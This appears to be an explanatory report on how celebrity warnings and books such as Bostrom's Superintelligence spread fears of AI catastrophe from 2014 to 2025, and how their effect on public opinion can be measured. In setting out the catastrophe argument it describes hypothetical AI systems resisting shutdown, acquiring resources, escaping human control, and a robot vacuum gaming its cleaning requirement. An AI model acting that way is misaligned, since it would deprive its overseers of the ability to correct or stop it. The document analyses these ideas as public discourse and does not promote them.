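# Celebrity warnings and bestselling books about AI catastrophe, 2014–2025, and their effect on public fears

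## The argument, its messengers and how their effect can be measured

Between 2014 and 2025, the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power spread from a small circle of researchers to a mass audience. Famous people did much to spread it. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates voiced concern in 2014 and 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published open letters in 2015 and 2023 and a public statement in 2025. Books reached readers whom the letters did not, most recently *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Such statements tend to come in waves of warnings, which appear within months of each other and which news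 coverage treats as one story.

Whether the warnings changed public fears is a separate question from whether they were right. The answer depends on what people heard, who they heard it from, and what counts as a change.

### The argument in four steps

A catastrophe argument is a reasoned case that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A bare warning asserts that conclusion and a film depicts it, but neither gives the reasons. The reasons run as follows:

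1. Machines may come to exceed humans at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Greater capability does not bring good goals with it.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Humans could therefore lose control.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own* argues that one is possible because no known principle rules out an AI more intelligent than any living person, and governments and companies are competing to build AI smarter than their rivals'. Designing machines is also an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent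 Machine* (1965). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object in their standard AI textbook that some problems may have hard limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve them, however clever its designer.

The second step is about motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (what an agent pursues for its own sake). *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Chess programs are a modest example, since they differ enormously in strength but all pursue the same end. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible. It doesn't establish how likely a system is to end up with a bad goal after engineers have tried to give it a good one, so an opponent can accept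 it and still expect them to succeed.

Bostrom also supplied the third step, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those goals help with almost anything. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove a difficult theorem is more likely to succeed if it keeps running than if someone switches it off, and its chance of success grows with the computing power it commands. If it picks whichever action gives the best chance of a proof, it has a reason to stay on and a reason to acquire more computers. The same reasons apply if the goal is making paperclips or curing a disease, and they don't require the machine to hate humans or wish to live. However, a machine whose goal includes accepting human correction would have less cause to resist it, and a weak machine would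 gain little by trying.

Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. A permanent loss of control would count as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects.

The conclusion is worded as "could", and how likely the outcome is depends on all four steps being true together. Someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 66 percent for the whole argument. Someone who gives each step 70 percent gets about 24 percent. Two people can therefore both call the argument sound and still disagree widely about the danger. The 2025 book makes a much stronger claim than "could", as its title shows.

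### Where the idea stood before 2014

The fear is much older than the argument. In *Will the computer outwit man*, published in *Fortune* magazine, Burck (1964) traced it through the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines, and thought that the electronic computer was giving this ancient fear some basis in reality.

Good had by then sketched most of the modern reasoning. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) expected that machines designing better machines would lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings." In the sentence later writers quote most, from his 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people had to make, provided it was "docile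 enough" to explain how they could control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

Thirty-five years later the well-known technologist Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, made a version of this argument in *Wired*, a mass-market magazine. In the cover story *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. His argument only partly overlaps with the four steps. Self-replication alarmed him most, because a robot or an engineered organism can copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also borrowed two scenarios in which intelligent machines lead to disaster. In the first, from a passage by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, humans gradually become so dependent on machine decisions that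 switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, superior robots outcompete people for matter, energy and space, as placental mammals once displaced South America's marsupials. Neither scenario needs a machine with a badly chosen goal. Joy proposed "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to pursue some lines of research, modelled on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

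The press already had images from science fiction to attach to these warnings. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported Joy's warning in a New Jersey newspaper under the line "Star Trek or Terminator?" Joy had grown up on *Star Trek*, and he asked why its Borg, a hive of part-robotic destroyers, had not made him worry sooner. Films had given the public a vivid image of hostile machines but, in his case at least, had not caused alarm. The image also fits the argument badly, because the theorem-prover is indifferent rather than an enemy soldier like the Terminator. Some critics think science fiction and the warnings influence each other. The Belgrade artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) sees speculation about AI, science fiction and the academic study of existential risk as entangled, and he attributes part of the speculation to opportunism.

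The argument took its present form in less visible places. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed in 2004 that designers should aim AI at what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and morality. He described AI as a global risk in a 2008 chapter for an Oxford University Press volume, and started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom published his theses in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) wrote that the topic had until then been mostly confined to conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at only about $1 million each.

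### What a famous name adds

In an endorsement, someone whose name influences an audience publicly supports an argument, book or letter. An endorsement can have an effect in three ways, which do not always occur together.

The most obvious effect of a well-known messenger is coverage. When Joy raised his worries with people who knew the field, they told him that experts had already written about all of it. He accepted that, but asked whether any of their writing had reached the public. His own essay did, and by October 2000 Dixon was calling him the issue's "front man", although the ideas were largely other people's.

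A famous name can also lend credibility. Few readers can check step three, so they may treat Hawking's belief in it as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what the famous person knows. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) relayed an article in which the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates lacked AI expertise and turned to working researchers instead. One of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. His objection applies to the film version of the argument but not to the four steps, none of which involves a machine waking up. Even real expertise did not always lend credibility. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about the subject, colleagues dismissed Stuart Russell,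 co-author of that standard textbook, as part of the field's older, pre-machine-learning school.

Lastly, a name can make a view safe to voice. The best-known account of this is by Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*; the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) reprinted parts of it that May. When Alexander took up the subject around 2007, most people told him to come back when anyone believed it besides "random Internet crackpots." Then Gates, Hawking and Musk announced that they were concerned, along with hundreds of other intellectuals. "So we came back," he wrote. The dismissal had changed by then: a few academics and businesspeople might believe this, people now said, but never real experts in the field. Alexander answered with a list of prominent AI researchers who had voiced such worries, among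 them Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. (The list closes with Good's sentence about the last invention, minus the proviso about docility.)

In this account, the famous names removed one of the skeptics' excuses for avoiding the argument, without winning it, and the skeptics fell back on another excuse. This is one participant's partisan recollection, but parts of it have support. Alexander quotes Russell as finding that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. If so, some of the later rise in expressed worry came from people who already held the view. *Diary of a Doomer* also describes open mockery giving way to polite lack of interest by about 2016, though it credits the change partly to a technical paper and a conference workshop. In *Why am I not terrified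 of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later cited Henry Kissinger's pondering the idea in the *Wall Street Journal* as a sign of how firmly it sat inside the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can hold publicly without losing standing.

A passage in the 2025 LessWrong discussion *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* suggests this might work because listeners notice whether a speaker seems ashamed of a belief or treats it as common sense. This advice is based on experience rather than an experiment.

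Naming people who hold a view does not show how common it is. Grace (2017) made this point about researchers in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. A good collection of quotations proves that worry is no longer fringe, but it shows little about the spread of opinion unless we know how many people were not quoted. She surveyed 355 machine-learning researchers to measure that spread.

### Five things a warning might change

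"Did the public become more afraid?" is several questions in one. In an invented example, a pollster calls Irene, a 52-year-old dental receptionist, in May and again in November. Between the calls, she watches a famous scientist warn about AI on breakfast television.

| Measure | What the pollster asks | May | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard anyone argue that AI could end humanity? | No | Yes |
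| Salience | What worries you most about the next twenty years? | Her pension, her son's rent | Her pension, her son's rent |
| Stated probability | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction this century? | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Priority for policy | Should the government treat this as a priority? | Not really | Yes, somebody should be checking |
| Pictured future | If AI went badly wrong, what would it look like? | Robots with guns | Robots with guns |

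Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind without prompting, so the pollster must not mention AI in the question that measures it. Irene's ten percent in May was a guess she made because someone asked for a number. By November she has heard the scientist say that the danger is decades off, so she halves it. She also wants the government to act, which is consistent with her lower estimate because a five percent chance of losing everybody is still a lot. A newspaper could report that the warning had backfired if it had only her estimates in the third row, or that it had worked if it had only her views on government action in the fourth.

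Real respondents split in similar ways. *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic* (2017), a blog post about a paper on expert forecasts, pointed out that machine-learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, yet, oddly, disagreed sharply about whether this made the problem important to work on.

The last row is the easiest to neglect. A warning can raise the other four measures and still leave the public afraid of a danger it never described. Someone who pictures armed robots, for example, may back a ban on military robots, which would do nothing about a system in a data center that quietly acquires computing power.

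### Why a rising poll proves little

Suppose that 30 percent of adults call AI a threat to human survival in May and 38 percent do in November, with a wave of warnings in between. If each poll surveyed 1,000 people, sampling error alone could shift the difference by about four points. An eight-point rise therefore probably reflects a real change in opinion, but something other than the warnings may have caused it.

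The figure may have been climbing already. If it had risen four points in each of the previous half-years, only four points of the latest rise remain to be explained. People may also have been responding to the technology itself. *Diary of a Doomer* attributes the next big shift among researchers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than to any change in the culture. One impressive new model can prompt a celebrity to speak and the public to worry in the same month, without either causing the other. Public fear can also lead to warnings, since editors and publishers look for them when readers are already anxious. Where a warning did play a part, the fame of the person giving it may not have been the reason. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to a skeptic in MIT Technology Review, attributes the impact of *Superintelligence*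 to the clarity of its explanation.

A flat poll does not prove that a warning had no effect. If one adult in ten hears the warning and a fifth of them change their minds, the national figure moves by two percentage points, which is within the sampling error.

Comparing people who read a book about extinction with people who did not is of limited use, because those who buy such a book tend to differ from others before they read it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read a warning and others to read something else. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from the reading. But participants see the warning only once, on a screen, because a researcher put it there, and they don't hear colleagues discuss it afterward.

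## Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Nick Bostrom worked out the argument for AI catastrophe at full length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 352-page book. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States at the start of September. Between those dates Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter, and it reached a *New York Times* bestseller list. The evidence that his tweet made it a bestseller is weaker than the order of events suggests.

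### From academic press to bestseller list

The publisher seems to have expected specialist readers. The retailer Bulk Bookstore's catalogue lists the $33.99 hardback of *Superintelligence* as "Professional and scholarly", but the 2016 paperback, which cost about half as much, as "General/trade". According to one later account, copies ran short early on and launch-day shipments were late.

*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces the two tweets Musk posted about the subject on 3 August. In one, he called the book worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to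 the main system. Twitter users shared or favorited the recommendation thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

The book then ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August. Musk's tweet came on 3 August, so nearly all the sales behind that rank came after it. The hardback was not due in American shops until 1 September, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), so the buyers presumably chose the e-book or got a copy early. These dates are consistent with the tweet having raised sales, but showing that it did would require sales figures for both July and August, and a rank doesn't give the number of copies sold.

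A second ranking is harder to date. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that the book was in the top 25 of the New York Times nonfiction e-book list "this week", but those weekly lists lag behind sales. The list of 17 August covered the week that ended on 2 August, the day before Musk's tweets (New York Times, 2014). They may have contributed a lot to the ranking if the book first appeared a week later, but not if it was already on that list.

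The *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* reviewed the book in July, before Musk mentioned it, and the *Economist* and the *Daily Telegraph* did so about a week after his tweet. FHI reported that the *Financial Times* had put it at the top of its summer reading list for science. Any of this coverage could have contributed to sales in August.

A later case gives clearer evidence of Musk's influence on book sales. In 2016 he told an interviewer that he was enjoying *Twelve Against the Gods*, a somewhat rare book from 1929. Fortune (2016) reported that its price on Amazon rose from about $6 to $99.99 within hours, and that the stock then sold out. The book had no new reviews or publicity campaign, so Musk almost certainly caused this. But only around a dozen copies were in stock, so the sellout is weak evidence of how many people he could persuade to buy a demanding work of philosophy.

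The tweet probably raised sales, but by an unknown amount. Seventeenth place on a specialist list may not have required a large increase, so Musk could have made the difference, though the book might have got there without him. Bostrom calls it a surprise bestseller on the web page for his later book *Deep Utopia*. The tweet also became an endorsement used to advertise the book, for example by the bookseller World of Books.

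### What Bostrom argues

Bostrom considers several ways superintelligence might arise. Engineers could program it, copy a human brain into a computer and run it faster, or connect brains to machines. Genetic enhancement could produce cleverer people, and networks of people and machines could become more intelligent as a whole. He thinks AI is the most plausible route. Brundage explains in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that software has advantages no brain shares, because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

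The next question is how fast a machine would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, a passage that Bostrom calls the takeoff. He describes its speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human developers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself.

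Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers supply 10 units of effort a year, recalcitrance stays at 1, and the system adds effort equal to half its level of ability. At level 20 the system contributes as much as its developers, and it gains 20 levels a year. At level 100 it gains 60 a year, and at level 1,000 it gains 510. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, it is 1 at level 20, 5 at level 100 and 50 at level 1,000. The gains are then 20, 12 and about 10 levels a year, so the system still improves itself but there is no explosion.

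Bostrom takes a fast or moderate takeoff seriously and writes that a slow one "cannot be excluded". Brundage sets out three objections to the faster versions, and each applies to a different part of the formula:

- **Effort.** The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, which people all over the world are improving. He sees no plausible way for one project to put in enough effort of its own to outrun everyone else.
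- **The link between effort and results.** Katja Grace looked at funding for technologies as a stand-in for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it strongly affects how fast they progress.
- **Recalcitrance.** The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks AI might hit a wall of growing complexity, in which case machines might become as smart as humans, with quicker access to knowledge, and go no further.

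Brundage's own view is that Bostrom makes an intelligence explosion worth studying but "hardly settles the issue".

The speed matters because, as Bostrom argues in his fifth chapter, a single project might get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. He combines this with two theses about goals from his 2012 paper to argue that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is likely to be a catastrophe. By default, such a machine would do what its designers asked for, which might not be what they wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

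The control problem is how to prevent this. Most of the obvious solutions turn out to be dangerous, including an "oracle" that only answers questions. Bostrom discusses better ones, but none in enough detail that anyone could build it soon. He illustrates the difficulty with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so they can raise an owl as a servant. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls first. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

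Bostrom writes in the preface that he expects to have made many mistakes. After reviewing expert opinion, he gives human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, but allows that it could come considerably sooner or much later. The results could include the end of poverty and disease, as well as human extinction. The *Economist*'s reviewer found much of the book speculative but, given these stakes, still valuable. Georg Diez, writing in *Der Spiegel*, thought the sober tone made the scenarios more exciting, because things he had mostly seen in films suddenly seemed plausible.

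News stories about the tweet left out much of this caution. Raw Story (2014) attributed to Bostrom the claim that humanity would "soon" lose its place as the most intelligent species. The story's web address runs Musk's two tweets together, so that "increasingly probable" refers to AI being more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The International Business Times article *Elon Musk* said the book "involves a robot uprising". Skeptics made a related mistake. Brundage points to opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI couldn't do, although Bostrom had argued that the safety problem might take decades to solve and so deserved an early start.

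### "Summoning the demon"

Musk's best-known warning came on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of aerospace studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The head of the department interviewed him on stage, and the audience then asked questions, mostly about space travel. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, one person asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was close to being ready for use.

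Musk answered only the second question, in about a hundred words. He said people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He then made the famous remark, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He recalled stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said it doesn't work out. Asked whether this ruled out sending HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to Mars, Musk replied that HAL would be like a puppy dog by comparison.

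News coverage soon dropped Musk's hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had said he was guessing. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) includes the guess in its full quotation, but its headline calls AI humanity's biggest existential threat without qualification.

The audience at MIT heard something quite different from what a reader of the book would have learned:

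| Question | Bostrom in the book | Musk at MIT |
|---|---|---|
| What is dangerous? | Superintelligence, which does not yet exist | "Artificial intelligence" |
| When might it come? | Human-level AI perhaps by mid-century, perhaps much later | No date, although the questioner asked how close AI was |
| How would it get ahead? | A takeoff that could be fast, moderate or slow | Not mentioned |
| Why would it do harm? | It pursues a badly chosen goal, and resources and survival help with almost any goal | The summoner wrongly thinks he can control the demon |
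| How likely is disaster? | Likely by default, if nobody solves the control problem first | "Probably" the biggest threat, with no estimate of how big |
| Could it go well? | Yes, extremely well | Not mentioned |
| What should people do? | Research control, cooperate between projects, share the benefits | Be careful, and perhaps regulate |

Listeners to Musk's brief remarks could do without Bostrom's takeoff formula, but it matters more that Musk left out the condition in Bostrom's warning. Bostrom argues that disaster is likely if people build superintelligence before they know how to control it, and that condition is the reason to research control. In the stories Musk referred to, the summoner always fails, so a listener might conclude that such research is pointless. The demon metaphor also implies malice, while the machine Bostrom describes is indifferent. The metaphor does preserve his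 point about overconfidence, since both the summoner and the sparrows in Bostrom's fable assume that they can work out control later.

Musk was more specific than Bostrom about what to do. Brundage complains that the book contains few concrete suggestions for acting on its concerns. Musk suggested one, oversight by regulators, though he didn't say what they should look for or forbid.

Someone curious about Musk's answer at MIT could still learn of the book from news coverage. In October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* linked the answer to his August recommendation of *Superintelligence* and noted that he had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a book on the same danger by the journalist James Barrat.

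### Did Musk help?

The organizations working on the problem welcomed the attention. Two days after the tweets, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), which had Bostrom on its board, published *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014). CSER's staff pointed out that news outlets covering Musk had also mentioned how few research centers studied such risks, and had named CSER and FHI. FHI counted more than 1,000 media pieces about its research in 2014 and called *Superintelligence* the highlight of its year.

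In its review of 2014, MIRI (2015) wrote that public outreach about its core concerns had "massively increased" even though its own outreach had declined. It gave most of the credit to others, including Bostrom for *Superintelligence* and Hawking and Musk for bringing the subject to the media. It believed this outreach was largely why Edge.org devoted its widely read annual question for 2015 to the long-term risks of AI.

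MIRI had an interest in the subject's success, and its account doesn't separate Musk's contribution from the others'. It also had no fundraising windfall in 2014, when it raised about $1.24 million, slightly less than in 2013. Excluding one donor's unusually large gifts in both years, the total grew only slightly, though MIRI had also chosen to put recruitment ahead of fundraising. In describing how it attracted researchers, MIRI said the book had been "quite helpful" in explaining why the field should exist.

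In early 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, part of which went to a center that Bostrom led. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the rise and closure of FHI, calls the gift the first major funding for technical work on the problem, but adds that others would later use Musk's enthusiasm against the institute. Bostrom said in a 2015 interview that his ideas were gaining traction at large technology companies. This suggests that he saw the year's publicity as compatible with serious influence, though he was commenting on the progress of his ideas and not on Musk.

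### A warner who also builds AI

Musk had not said at MIT whether he planned to enter the field, but he had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that aimed for human-level intelligence in vision, language and motor control. The International Business Times noted the investment in its story about the tweet.

In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity. He left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 percent. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that the outcome would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

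None of this affects the strength of the argument's four steps, but it matters to anyone who took Musk's belief as evidence, because his conduct is evidence of what he believes.

Musk's critics can argue that founding two AI companies discredits his warnings, since a person who really saw a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would hardly build the technology responsible. Warnings can also help an AI company by making its product sound powerful, and a pause would have given a newcomer like xAI time to catch up with OpenAI. But Musk gave his 2014 warnings more than a year before OpenAI existed and almost nine years before xAI, so they can't have begun as advertising for either.

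Musk's defenders can reply that he was consistent. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, and the first project to get far ahead could impose its goals on the world, then it matters a great deal who runs that project, and a builder who worries about the danger may be better than one who doesn't. This reasoning draws on Bostrom's fifth chapter, but it also assumes that the worried builder's laboratory is safer and that its arrival doesn't make other laboratories hurry.

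Musk's record makes both assumptions look doubtful. OpenAI was his first attempt to create a safer AI developer, but within eight years he was denouncing it and starting a rival. Bostrom had stressed cooperation between AI projects, which becomes harder with each new competitor. Founding the two companies is compatible with either reading of Musk's motives. A better test would be a costly choice, such as holding back a profitable model because of a safety problem while competitors released theirs.

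## Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the open letters of 2015

Stephen Hawking warned newspaper readers about superintelligence a few months before Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he was worried too. That year FLI published two open letters, one about AI safety research and the other about weapons, and many of the same famous people signed both. In each case the original text was milder or more specific than the version most people came across.

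### Hawking's article and his BBC interview

Hawking wrote his article in the spring of 2014 with Stuart Russell and two MIT physicists, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a rogue artificial intelligence. The Huffington Post ran the article, as did the British newspaper The Independent, under the title *Stephen Hawking*. The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, would be "potentially our worst mistake in history."

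They first warned that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later bring the economy both great wealth and great upheaval. They then argued that no physical law prevents a machine from out-computing the human brain, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as I. J. Good had pointed out in 1965. It might outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders. In the short term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, but in the long term it depends on "whether it can be controlled at all." They compared the arrival of superintelligence to a message from aliens due in a few decades, to which humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on. Yet almost nobody outside a few nonprofits, including FLI and MIRI, was doing serious research on the problem.

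The article covers the first and last of the four steps in the catastrophe argument. It doesn't discuss goals, so readers learn that people might lose control of a machine but not why the machine would then do harm. The alien analogy partly fills this gap, because most readers can think of reasons to be wary of aliens.

Symons reported in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* that the article received only "modest attention", although two major outlets had run it. He quoted James Hamblin of *The Atlantic*, who already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and wondered whether he needed to add a singularity. TechRadar headlined its story *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, although the scientists had mentioned Siri only as an achievement that later ones would probably dwarf.

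Hawking's next warning, in December 2014, spread much further. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the BBC was interviewing him partly about new software that predicted his next words. The question about AI came up because machine-learning experts at the British firm SwiftKey had helped to upgrade the system, as the interviewer explained in BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*

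Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* later printed the answer at length. Hawking said the existing "primitive forms" of AI had "proved very useful", but he thought "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and "would be superseded."

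People mostly repeated Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014), a short wire report, also kept his remark about useful primitive forms and his reasoning about evolution. Others cut more, and The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* quoted the sentence without the words "I think". Its author was nonetheless glad that someone so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the issue. Reports usually kept the word "full", but it means little without the preceding sentence, in which Hawking distinguished the software he relied on from a machine that nobody had built.

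Even Hawking's complete answer gives only part of the argument. Like Hans Moravec's scenario of superior robots, it describes competition between species, which can happen whatever goals the machines have. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, told the BBC that anyone working in AI should welcome Hawking's intervention, but that people should take talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt." Hawking had not said that full AI was imminent. The BBC illustrated the story with a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

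Hawking gave the two warnings within eight months, and their content was similar, so his fame can't explain why the second got so much more attention. The BBC's reach and a sentence short enough for a headline probably helped. Musk's remark about summoning the demon had also appeared in October, so by December editors could add Hawking to a running story.

### Gates on Reddit

In late January 2015, Gates was answering questions from users of the discussion site Reddit when one of them asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption in his reply.

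"I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. He expected that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well". He thought their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and some others, and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

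Gates endorsed the concern but gave no reason why superintelligence would be dangerous, and the phrase "existential threat" was the questioner's. He did say that jobs would be affected first and that superintelligence would come decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates* ran under the line "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans", which leaves out the prefix "super", the delay of decades and the jobs. In the same session, Gates also talked about Personal Agent, a Microsoft project that would use AI to help people remember things and decide what to pay attention to.

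The Week also pointed out that Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research division, had said days earlier that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Readers who wanted to defer to an authority therefore had to choose between Bill Gates and one of Microsoft's leading AI researchers.

### The January letter and Musk's $10 million

In early January 2015 FLI brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for three days to discuss AI safety. It invited no reporters so that people could speak candidly. On 11 January it published an open letter. The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

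The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signatories praised the field's progress, thought that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and came closest to a warning when they wrote of "avoiding potential pitfalls" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

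The letter was mild enough that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did Horvitz, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who soon became one of the best-known skeptics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, which was open to anyone online. The signatures are good evidence that leading AI researchers supported work on safety, but they don't show that those researchers feared for human survival.

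FLI attached a longer research agenda, which appears as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Most of what comes first is about the near future: which jobs machines will take over and when, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, how to protect privacy, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The technical part divides the problem of making AI reliable into four areas:

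- **Verification:** "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity:** "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Validity is closest to the catastrophe argument. A proof that an AI system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Such a proof can be flawless and still not protect anyone, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. The second problem can arise even in a very simple machine. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will meet this requirement by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again and again, although the owner wanted a clean floor.

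The agenda then turns to machines that might surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. It compares studying them to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even though a fire is unlikely. The probability of building such machines need only be "non-negligible" to justify the research, and few researchers could confidently put it lower. As an example of an expert wrongly dismissing a technology, the agenda cites Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

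Rutherford's mistake shows that a confident expert can be wrong about what is impossible, though many technologies that experts doubted never arrived. The comparison with insurance also has a weakness, because an insurer has promised to pay if the house burns down, whereas research on AI safety may produce nothing useful.

#### "Protect humanity from machines"

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) appeared within days of the letter. It accused CNET and BBC News of reporting the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. Neither story quoted anyone who had helped prepare the letter. The magazine's writer complained that hurried reporters kept repeating old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom specialized in AI.

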